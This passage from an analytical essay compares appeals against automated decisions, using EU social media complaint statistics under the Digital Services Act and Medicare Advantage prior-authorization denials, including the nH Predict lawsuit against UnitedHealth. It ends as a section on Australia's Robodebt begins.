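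Platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to a public EU database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million entries from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of their entries as fully automated, although their own summary reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labelled nearly all of its entries as manual but reported acting on the same day that users posted the content, a combination the researchers consider implausible. If the messages to users contain the same labels, the midwife can't rely on her message to find out whether a person saw the video.

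Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a user whose post is removed at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. The DSA therefore requires human involvement in deciding complaints, but not in the original moderation decision. It does not specify how much work the staff must do, so software could still sort the complaints and suggest the answers.

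Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, either after Instagram rejects her complaint or without complaining to Instagram first. Instagram pays the body's fees, and she pays nothing or a nominal amount. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind Instagram, which only has to engage with the process in good faith. A court can bind Instagram, and Article 54 lets her claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. But a lawsuit over one video about a breastfeeding class would hardly be worth the cost.

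### How many complaints succeed

Platforms now publish their moderation figures in a common EU format, first used for July to December 2025. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the figures that very large platforms reported for that period. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million of the disputed decisions, or 39.1 per cent. These totals leave out Google Search, which received 17.8 million complaints but published no outcomes.

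*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, converted figures from eight social media platforms' reports to monthly averages. For TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Snapchat, these averages match Maynard's complaint totals almost exactly, assuming 30-day months.

For YouTube, Maynard counts 7.0 million complaints, of which 9.6 per cent succeeded, while the Danish averages come to about 410,000 complaints, of which 27 per cent succeeded. Advertising probably explains the difference, because YouTube lists data on ads separately in several parts of its report. Using the smaller YouTube figure would raise the overturn rate for all platforms from 39 to about 44 per cent.

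TikTok, Instagram and Facebook decided 68 per cent of the complaints and made 71 per cent of the reversals. The overall reversal rate is 39.1 per cent, or 35.5 per cent without TikTok. Shopping services also raise the overall rate, since SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent of disputed decisions and Google Shopping 90.3 per cent. Many of those disputes probably concern product listings, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often complaints about deleted opinions succeed.

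The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower rate, reporting that platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions users have appealed through the platforms' own procedures since the DSA began to apply. Appeals may have become more successful, but a different way of counting could also explain the gap. Adding Google Search's complaints to Maynard's total, as though none had succeeded, lowers his rate to 28 per cent.

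In August, platforms published their reports for the first half of 2026. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in that period, 94.1 per cent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. It had 3,738 moderators for the EU, up slightly from six months earlier but down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. Social Media Today reports that Meta reduced its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 to 5,900. Unless complaints also fall, each remaining moderator will have more to review.

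### How many decisions people appeal

Calculating an appeal rate also requires the number of moderation decisions. Platforms report how many decisions they made on their own initiative, without a user report or an order from an authority, but Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati points out that they publish no total for all moderation. The rates in this table are therefore approximate. They divide monthly complaints by monthly own-initiative decisions in the second half of 2025, and some complaints may also come from people who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post.

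| Platform | Complaints per month | Complaints per 100 decisions | Share of complaints that led to a reversal | Median time to handle a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 6.0 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 15.5 | 40% | 12 minutes |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 3.9 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,156 | 3.1 | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 1.4 | 27% | 4 hours |
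| Pinterest | 55,237 | 0.2 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 3.8 | 69% | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 0.7 | 12% | 11 hours |

Across the eight platforms, people complained about roughly 4.3 of every 100 decisions, and the platforms reversed 1.7 of every 100. The public database would be a worse basis for this calculation because it contains only about 170,000 own-initiative decisions by YouTube outside advertising, compared with 30 million in YouTube's report. The database figure would imply that YouTube received more than twice as many complaints as it made decisions.

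Pinterest's appeal rate may be very low because many people do not notice its measures or no longer care about the items affected. Trujillo and colleagues found that the typical item in the database was more than a year old when Pinterest acted on it. About half of Pinterest's measures only limit who sees an item. X's low overturn rate is misleading because 71 per cent of the complaints it received never got a decision. Of the complaints it did decide, about a fifth succeeded.

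The short handling times raise the question of whether people really review the complaints, as Article 20 requires. The platforms' reports do not show whether they do. If TikTok's EU moderators at the end of 2025 had shared its complaints equally, each would have had about 34 per working day. That is manageable, although the moderators also had other work.

### What the overturn rate may reflect

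A platform that reverses 40 per cent of disputed decisions may make many mistakes, although an overturn rate is not an error rate. The platform's own accuracy figures do not rule that out. According to Global Dating Insights, TikTok reported that later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025, leaving 2.4 per cent wrong. But the decisions TikTok reversed after complaints equal 2.8 per cent of its own-initiative decisions, and that figure excludes mistakes that nobody appealed.

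The gap at Instagram is wider. Its reported precision, the share of automated interventions that were justified, is 97 per cent, yet it reversed the equivalent of 6.2 per cent of its decisions. The two measures may cover different decisions, since people also appeal against decisions by human moderators. Staff may also grant doubtful complaints about removals that a quality check would count as correct. But there would have to be many such cases to explain a reversal rate twice the reported error rate of 3 per cent.

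Alternatively, people may mainly appeal the decisions that are wrong. More than 90 per cent of LinkedIn's decisions concern scams, prohibited products and, above all, fake accounts. Somebody whose thousand fake accounts are closed will probably open new ones rather than appeal, whereas a job seeker whose real account was mistaken for a fake has good reason to appeal. LinkedIn could then reverse most of the decisions people appeal even if nearly all its decisions were right.

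A field experiment on Reddit shows how strongly the selection of appeals can affect the overturn rate. Shubham Atreja and colleagues, in *AppealMod* (2024), required randomly chosen banned users of a community with over 29 million members to supply more information before a moderator would read their appeal. Moderators saw only 30 per cent of these users' appeals but granted about as many as in the control group. The overturn rate among the appeals they read therefore roughly tripled, although the bans were no worse than before.

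Platforms can also discourage weak complaints directly. Under Article 23 of the DSA, they can warn people who often file plainly unfounded complaints, then temporarily stop handling complaints from them. According to Maynard, platforms issued 1.65 million of these suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube issued 1.5 million of them.

A high overturn rate may also be part of a business model in which software makes the first decisions cheaply and people review only those that users complain about. Suppose a human check takes 30 seconds. Checking all 42 million of TikTok's own-initiative decisions in a month would take about 2,200 full-time employees, while checking the 2.5 million complaints would take about 130. This saving comes partly to the detriment of people who are wrongly moderated and do not complain.

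Instagram's results fit this explanation fairly well. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeal process does not let people explain their disagreement or attach evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If so, Instagram's reviewers mostly looked at the same material again and still reversed 40 per cent of the decisions, which suggests that the first review was hasty. Meta denies any breach and points to changes to its appeal tools. Other platforms may have the same problem, since KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists the rules on internal complaints among those that most often drew a negative opinion from auditors.

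To find out which explanation is right, platforms could first have staff recheck a random sample of unappealed decisions without knowing the original result. They could then compare overturn rates for automated and human decisions to see whether the software makes more of the mistakes.

To find out whether people who appeal have stronger cases than those who don't, a platform could offer a random group of users an appeal with a single tap. If the additional complaints also succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, wrong decisions would be common among users who normally don't complain. A success rate of 5 per cent would mean that most people with good cases already complain. Reviewers should also record whether they reversed a decision because of new information, a misapplied rule or a rule that had changed.

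How often moderation decisions are wrong matters a great deal for people who do not complain. If 10 per cent of TikTok's own-initiative decisions were wrong, it would be making 4.2 million mistakes a month. TikTok reverses 1.2 million decisions a month after complaints, so at least 3 million mistakes would remain.

### What happens out of court

Very few people take a dispute beyond a platform's internal complaints process. Very large platforms reported 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. They lost 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 disputes that ended in a decision. Maynard wonders whether only strong cases get that far or whether platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions. The records of the busiest dispute settlement bodies suggest that platforms often lose simply because they do not submit the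 disputed content.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were within its remit, and made about 10,300 decisions. In 72 per cent of those, the centre decided for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content by the deadline, usually 30 days. It reviewed the content in only 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of them. Users won 88 per cent of all decisions, including the defaults, which is close to the figure that platforms reported for all such bodies.

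Even the 59 per cent mixes very different disputes:

| What the user wanted | Disputes within the remit | Reviewed with the content | Decided against the platform after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Their own content back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Somebody else's content removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The midwife's case belongs in the middle row, where the results are close to even. Organisations brought many of the disputes about other people's content. The Slovak group digiQ, for example, won 84 per cent of its reviewed cases, most of which were about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or nobody had assessed.

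People who lose their accounts fare worst. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account disputes. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the post that led to the suspension, or send only the short description on the user's profile. The user then receives a decision in her favour, but no one has examined whether she broke a rule. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from people who find this frustrating.

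*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that nine out-of-court dispute settlement bodies are certified, in eight member states. Some of the article's contributors work for User Rights, one of the nine, and the others work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success. In 2025 User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the proceedings it concluded. But among disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights decided 66 per cent on the basis of missing information, nearly always in the user's favour.

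The funding of these bodies deserves some suspicion. Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains. It now depends on fees that platforms pay for each case, according to RTÉ. Since users choose the body and platforms pay, a body could attract more business by finding for users, though the centre sided with the platform in 41 per cent of the cases it reviewed.

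### How often platforms comply

A decision that does not bind the platform does little for the user unless the platform acts on it. User Rights checked whether platforms ended up treating the content as it had recommended. TikTok did so in nearly 90 per cent of cases and Meta's platforms in about 13 per cent. These figures overstate how often platforms changed their decisions, because they include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform.

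Complainants succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and under 7 per cent at Meta. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform, and in 35.8 per cent of its completed cases the platform then reversed its decision before a ruling. One platform did this in more than half of its cases and another in about 2 per cent, so the midwife's chances depend heavily on where she posted her video.

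Appeals Centre Europe does not receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions, and where it has followed up, compliance has been poor. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes from digiQ and two other civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The DSA requires platforms to publish the share of out-of-court decisions they implement, so a regulator could compare their figures with those of the bodies that made the decisions.

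Platforms can reasonably argue that they should not have to obey default decisions, which a dispute settlement body makes without seeing the content at issue. Restoring a suspended account could bring back a fraudster if nobody has reviewed the account's last post. The argument is less convincing when the platform itself failed to give the body the post.

### Whether an appeal makes people feel fairly treated

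Even an unsuccessful appeal might leave people feeling that the platform treated them fairly. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested this in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), an online experiment about Facebook's moderation. Participants faced an unfavourable automated decision and had either no way to appeal or one of several forms of appeal. The researchers then measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants found the decision making, and how much control they felt they had.

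None of the appeal designs improved any of these perceptions compared with having no appeal. What participants wrote helps explain why. Many disputed the decision itself, but some objected to Facebook moderating such content at all, to its use of automation or to its inconsistency. A reviewer who can only restore or reject one post cannot address those objections.

Later research is mixed. In Yurrita's experiment with loan applicants, being able to appeal did raise perceived procedural fairness. People may expect more from a bank's appeal process than from Facebook's, or the difference may come from how the two experiments presented the appeal. Christina Pan and colleagues showed US Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them (*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, 2022). Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than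 algorithms or juries of users, but whether they agreed with the outcome mattered more than who had decided.

That study did not test appeals, but it suggests that a new form or a friendlier message will do little for someone who still thinks the result is wrong. A better reason for platforms to offer appeals is that appeals restore millions of posts and accounts.

### When a restored post has lost its audience

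Many posts restored on appeal come back too late to reach most of their audience. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023), by Jürgen Pfeffer, Daniel Matter and Anahit Sargsyan, uses repeated records of tweets' view counts to estimate that a typical tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes, and that about 95 per cent of tweets get hardly any after a day. X, formerly Twitter, takes a median of 104 hours to handle a complaint. By then, a post that X removed straight after publication has usually missed nearly its whole audience. A post that X removed after a week loses far fewer views to the delay.

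Instagram's 12 minutes would be fast enough for the midwife, but they are counted only from when she complains. If she is at work and doesn't see the message until Monday evening, the video will already have been offline all day. If Instagram rejects her complaint and she turns to Appeals Centre Europe, she can expect to wait about 65 days for a decision, long after Wednesday's class. A Czech photographer who went to the centre in December 2025 over an artistic nude on Facebook got the picture back in March 2026. A picture restored that late is still useful in a portfolio, but the midwife's advertisement would be worthless by then. Article 20 also does not require Instagram to show a restored video to the people who would have seen it on Monday.

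A platform could avoid this loss by leaving a post up until a person has confirmed the software's judgement. Waiting would be indefensible for terrorist propaganda or images of child abuse, because they would also reach most of their audience in the first hours. It makes more sense for suspected nudity in a video from a midwife whose account has never broken a rule. Platforms could also handle complaints about posts on scheduled events first, and show wrongly removed posts in people's feeds again as if they were new.

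## Appeals against denied care in Medicare Advantage

Older Americans with private Medicare insurance appeal about one in nine refusals to cover care, and they win about four in five of those appeals. Users of most social media platforms succeed less often when they complain about a removed post. But patients may go without treatment if they don't appeal, or get it too late even if they win.

### How insurers approve care in advance

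Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. More than half of the people enrolled have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage and must include at least what traditional Medicare covers. According to the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, the government pays these insurers a fixed monthly amount for each person, however much care they use. An insurer therefore saves money when it refuses care, whether or not the patient needs it.

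Insurers make many of these refusals through prior authorization, a requirement that they approve a treatment before they cover it. Nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage needs approval for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of government data by the health policy organisation KFF. In 2024 insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests, 7.7 per cent of the total. A partial refusal might allow 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions.

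Suppose an 82-year-old woman breaks her hip. After surgery, the hospital asks her insurer to cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists would help her walk again. Such a stay cost an average of $16,000 in traditional Medicare in 2023, so the insurer has a legitimate reason to check that she needs it.

If the insurer refuses to cover a patient's admission, she or her doctor can appeal to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its refusal, an independent reviewer examines the case. If the insurer instead approves the stay and later stops paying, she can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body that reviews such decisions for Medicare. In either case, she can appeal further to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council.

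### What nH Predict does

The best-known software in this field is nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long she will stay in the nursing facility, how much therapy she will need and how well she will recover. The patients suing UnitedHealth call it artificial intelligence, and the company calls it a "data-driven care support tool". Neither description shows whether it uses machine learning or simpler statistics.

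UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how naviHealth's staff use the estimates. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals) plan patients' return home and decide when to check whether patients still need the facility. Coordinators can extend coverage but not end it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who, according to the company, apply Medicare's rules to the patient's records without relying on nH Predict.

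Even on this account, the software could influence who loses cover. If nH Predict estimates that the postal worker will need 16 days, her coordinator may schedule a review for about then, and a physician can then end her cover. A patient with an estimate of 30 days might not be reviewed until later. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the dates. If they do, the software has less influence.

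### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of physicians and made employees follow its results under threat of dismissal, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate because patients won more than 90 per cent of appeals, though that figure would measure how often appealed denials were overturned rather than how often the tool was wrong.

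The plaintiffs also allege that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth promptly issued another denial, and that this could continue until the patient gave up. They say the company also paid the few claims that came close to a final ruling, which ended those cases before a court could review them.

UnitedHealth replies that only physicians deny coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, part of the company, described nH Predict as a guide to what care a patient may need and said the lawsuit "has no merit" (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

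In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed two of the seven claims in the case to proceed. He dismissed the other five because federal Medicare law overrides most state law on these plans. Medicare patients must normally complete the whole appeals process before suing, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim waived this requirement because, if the allegations are true, patients could hardly ever complete the process. He also accepted that the plaintiffs had suffered harm that a later payment could not repair.

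The remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's contracts with its customers, in which the company promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care. The court will examine whether the company kept that promise, so the plaintiffs could win without showing that any particular denial was medically wrong.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company does not have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests the software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought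 its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

The plaintiffs also argue that customers overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised human decisions. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth raised this defence too late. Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected customers, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began.

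### How many denials involve software

Nobody outside the insurers knows what share of Medicare Advantage denials involve AI or any other software. According to KFF, insurers must report how many requests they approve and deny, how many denials people appeal, and how those appeals are decided. These figures don't show which denials involved software. The federal agency that runs Medicare is testing more detailed reporting by plan and type of service, which it expects to extend to all plans in 2027, but the new data would not show this either.

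A useful count would also need a definition of "involve". If nH Predict influenced the date of a review, and a physician then read the patient's file and ended her coverage, people could reasonably disagree about whether AI was involved in the denial.

Counting the denials that doctors signed would reveal little about the part software played in them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case when rejecting claims in batches, a figure that Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026) repeats. Cigna's software applied a fairly simple rule, checking whether the diagnosis was on a list of those for which the company would pay for the procedure. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. The claims were for care that patients had already received, so the case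 illustrates the problem but is not evidence about prior authorization in Medicare Advantage.

### What 1,000 denials reveal

KFF found that people appealed 11.5 per cent of prior authorization denials in 2024 and that insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials they appealed. The appeal rate was 7.5 per cent in 2019, and the overturn rate has been above 80 per cent every year since then. For every 1,000 denials in 2024:

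- people appealed 115;
- insurers overturned about 93 of those and upheld about 22;
- nobody appealed the other 885.

If every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, anywhere from about 9 to about 98 per cent of the 1,000 denials could have been wrong. The total would be 93 if all 885 unappealed denials were right, and 978 if they were all wrong.

The same calculation works for any appeal rate *a* and overturn rate *s*:

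*a* × *s* ≤ share of denials that are wrong ≤ *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appeals. A higher overturn rate raises both limits by the same amount. Only more appeals, or evidence about unappealed denials, can narrow the gap.

Figures for care after a hospital stay show how the limits vary. They come from two reviews by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's internal watchdog, of requests that insurers received in June 2024: *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Some of the denial and appeal rates come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The 19 insurers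 in the reviews cover about 86 per cent of people in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for clinicians in long-term care.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
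| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

The inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of the requests for nursing facilities and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97 per cent of them. These figures are a reason to examine naviHealth's work but not evidence against nH Predict, because, according to UnitedHealth, coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before the month under review.

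### Why insurers reverse so many denials

An insurer may overturn a denial because it made a mistake. KFF notes that it may also do so because the doctor sent a document with the appeal that was missing from the first request. In that case, the insurer may have correctly refused an incomplete request, even though the patient needed the care.

Insurers also have a reason to reverse their denials on appeal. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's star rating, Medicare's published measure of quality, according to KFF. Since few people appeal, an insurer could deny freely and then approve nearly every appeal. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 per cent of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to the Becker's article *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Either almost all of those denials were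 wrong or the company hardly contests such appeals. If it hardly contests them, whether the postal worker gets a place in a nursing facility depends more on whether somebody files an appeal than on the condition of her hip.

In traditional Medicare, where no insurer has a star rating to protect, patients and providers won 28.7 per cent of first-level appeals over prior authorization in 2022, a much lower share than in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is rough, because traditional Medicare requires prior authorization for only a few services, many of them especially prone to overuse.

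### What an audit of denied requests found

The best evidence on denials that nobody appealed comes from random samples of all denials. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of about 250 denials by 15 of the largest insurers from the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The report estimated that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

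Some insurers applied stricter criteria than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the file already contained enough. APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association, reports that one insurer refused to approve a transfer from hospital to a nursing facility for a patient who had a skin infection and pressure ulcers and could not walk. The insurer later reversed its decision.

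AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading and stressed that insurers had approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). That figure shows how often insurers refuse care, not how often their refusals are wrong. The sample size is a fairer concern, since the reviewers objected to only 33 of 247 denials. If it had been a simple random sample, the true share of denials they would object to would probably lie between about 9 and 18 per cent, still a far narrower range than 9 to 98.

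If 13 per cent of denials were also wrong in 2024, that would be 130 of every 1,000. If the 93 that insurers overturned were all among them, 37 wrong denials would remain among the 885 that nobody appealed, or about 4 per cent. Patients and doctors would be very good at picking out the wrong denials. But the auditors and the insurers may have applied different standards. The auditors asked whether the original request met Medicare's rules, whereas an insurer deciding an appeal may have new documents or may want to avoid the independent reviewer.

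The audit is also too old to settle the matter, because UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for its Medicare Advantage plans on 1 July 2019, three weeks after the week the auditors studied. A new audit could sample recent denials, record which software the insurer used and have physicians judge each case without knowing the insurer's decision. It would also need to be larger, because 250 cases are too few to compare tools or types of care.

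The inspector general has recommended that the Medicare agency regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and any contractor involved. The agency has neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, which remains open. The data would be much more informative if they also included what software was used.

### Why so few people appeal

The postal worker receives the refusal in a hospital bed a few days after surgery. She may be in pain, confused by medication or too tired to read a letter about coverage criteria. A relative can appeal for her, but not every patient has a relative who can spend a week making phone calls. Patients who are sicker and more alone probably need the care more and are less able to appeal.

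People also need to know that they can appeal and what would persuade the reviewer. The postal worker probably cannot tell which part of her medical record would rebut the refusal, but her physical therapist might know at once to point out that she cannot yet stand up safely without help.

Doctors can appeal for their patients, but nobody pays them for the time it takes. Economy for Everyone cites a survey by the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, which found that practices handle 39 authorization requests per physician a week and spend about 12 hours on them, or roughly 18 minutes each, before any appeal. In the association's surveys, doctors who do not always appeal commonly say that they expect to lose, that the patient cannot wait or that they lack the staff. Because four in five appeals succeed, publishing the success rates might lead more doctors to appeal.

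Some people have good reasons not to appeal. The postal worker may decide she would rather recover at home, her doctor may submit a better request instead, or they may agree that the insurer was right. Differences between insurers suggest that the procedure also affects whether people appeal. In 2024 people appealed 1.6 per cent of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9 per cent at CVS Health. Interviews with a random sample of people who did not appeal could show how many had accepted the decision and how many had given up.

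### When winning comes too late

An insurer has up to 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal about care that a patient hasn't yet received, and up to 30 days for an ordinary one. An initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF. The postal worker may spend those days in a hospital bed, losing strength she will need to walk again. She may also have to pay a daily charge for the longer stay.

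The insurer normally has to give her at least two days' notice before it stops paying for her stay in the nursing facility. She can stay while she appeals, but if she loses, she has to pay for the extra days. At 400 dollars a day, two weeks would cost her 5,600 dollars. A patient without the savings to take that risk may have to go home, and even if she wins, she has lost the days of therapy in between. Judge Tunheim gave weight to this when he waived the requirement to finish the appeals process.

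Winning an appeal may also protect a patient only briefly. If the plaintiffs are right about repeated denials, a patient could win her appeal, receive a new denial notice two days later and have to appeal again. The statistics would still count her first appeal as a success. Continuing coverage until an independent reviewer had decided would protect patients much better, but insurers would have to pay for some care that patients don't need, and more people might appeal just to gain time.

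### Rules on software in these decisions

Since 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and to assess medical necessity for each patient individually, considering her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. A physician or other suitable health professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the Medicare agency explained in guidance that software may assist with these decisions, but a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending a patient's coverage.

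If nH Predict estimated 16 days for the postal worker, the insurer would therefore still have to examine how well she could walk on day 16. It is hard to prove that the insurer did so, because a physician who only follows the estimate can still write a letter that mentions the patient's clinical notes, and she cannot see how long he spent on her file. The agency proposed further safeguards for AI in late 2024 but decided the following spring not to adopt them.

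California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision. The law covers AI, algorithms and other software, so it also applies to software that follows a simple rule. It also prohibits insurers from basing decisions solely on data about groups of patients.

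But California's law probably does not protect people in Medicare Advantage. Federal standards for these plans override state laws, except those on licensing and insurers' solvency, which is why Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth. A Californian with ordinary private insurance may therefore lose the state law's protection when she joins Medicare Advantage at 65.

In 2026, federal rules began requiring insurers to answer ordinary requests within 7 days instead of 14, and to publish how many requests they approve, deny and approve after an appeal. The first figures, for 2025, show denial rates from 2 to 25 per cent (Hughes, 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). The figures may help people choose a plan, but they do not cover insurers' use of software.

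Members of Congress have also proposed penalties for insurers that overturn too many of their denials on appeal. An insurer could avoid such a penalty by making fewer wrong denials, but also by rejecting more appeals. Penalties based on random audits would be harder to avoid in that way.

The government has also brought AI-assisted authorization into traditional Medicare. A pilot called WISeR began in six states on 1 January 2026. It applies to services that the Medicare agency considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. The agency says a human clinician must make any decision to refuse. It pays the companies that run the reviews a share of the money they save Medicare, so they too can gain from refusing care.

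Officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but some doctors and patients have called Medicare's AI pilot "horrendous" and full of red tape (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). In June, Democratic lawmakers worried about delays in care asked the agency for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

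## Reversing automated debts after the fact: Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

The Australian government and the state of Michigan eventually had to reverse tens or hundreds of thousands of automated decisions, including many that nobody had appealed, whereas a successful appeal against a Medicare insurer reverses one refusal. Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed debts from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, and Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Both systems compared two sets of income records using fixed rules rather than machine learning, and counted a mismatch against anyone who could not explain it.

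### How income averaging created a debt

Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes.

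For example, a cook might earn A$26,000 in a year, all of it in 13 fortnights of full-time work. In the other 13 fortnights she has no job, correctly reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefit. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 each time she claimed. Under a simplified version of the real income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. On the averaged figures she should have received only A$50 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

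This error doesn't cancel out over the year. Averaging understates her income in the fortnights when she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so the understatement doesn't reduce her debt. The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady full-time jobs rarely need unemployment benefit. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about the mistake in 2017 and later analysed the scheme's data for the public inquiry. He recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

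### How the burden of proof moved to the recipient

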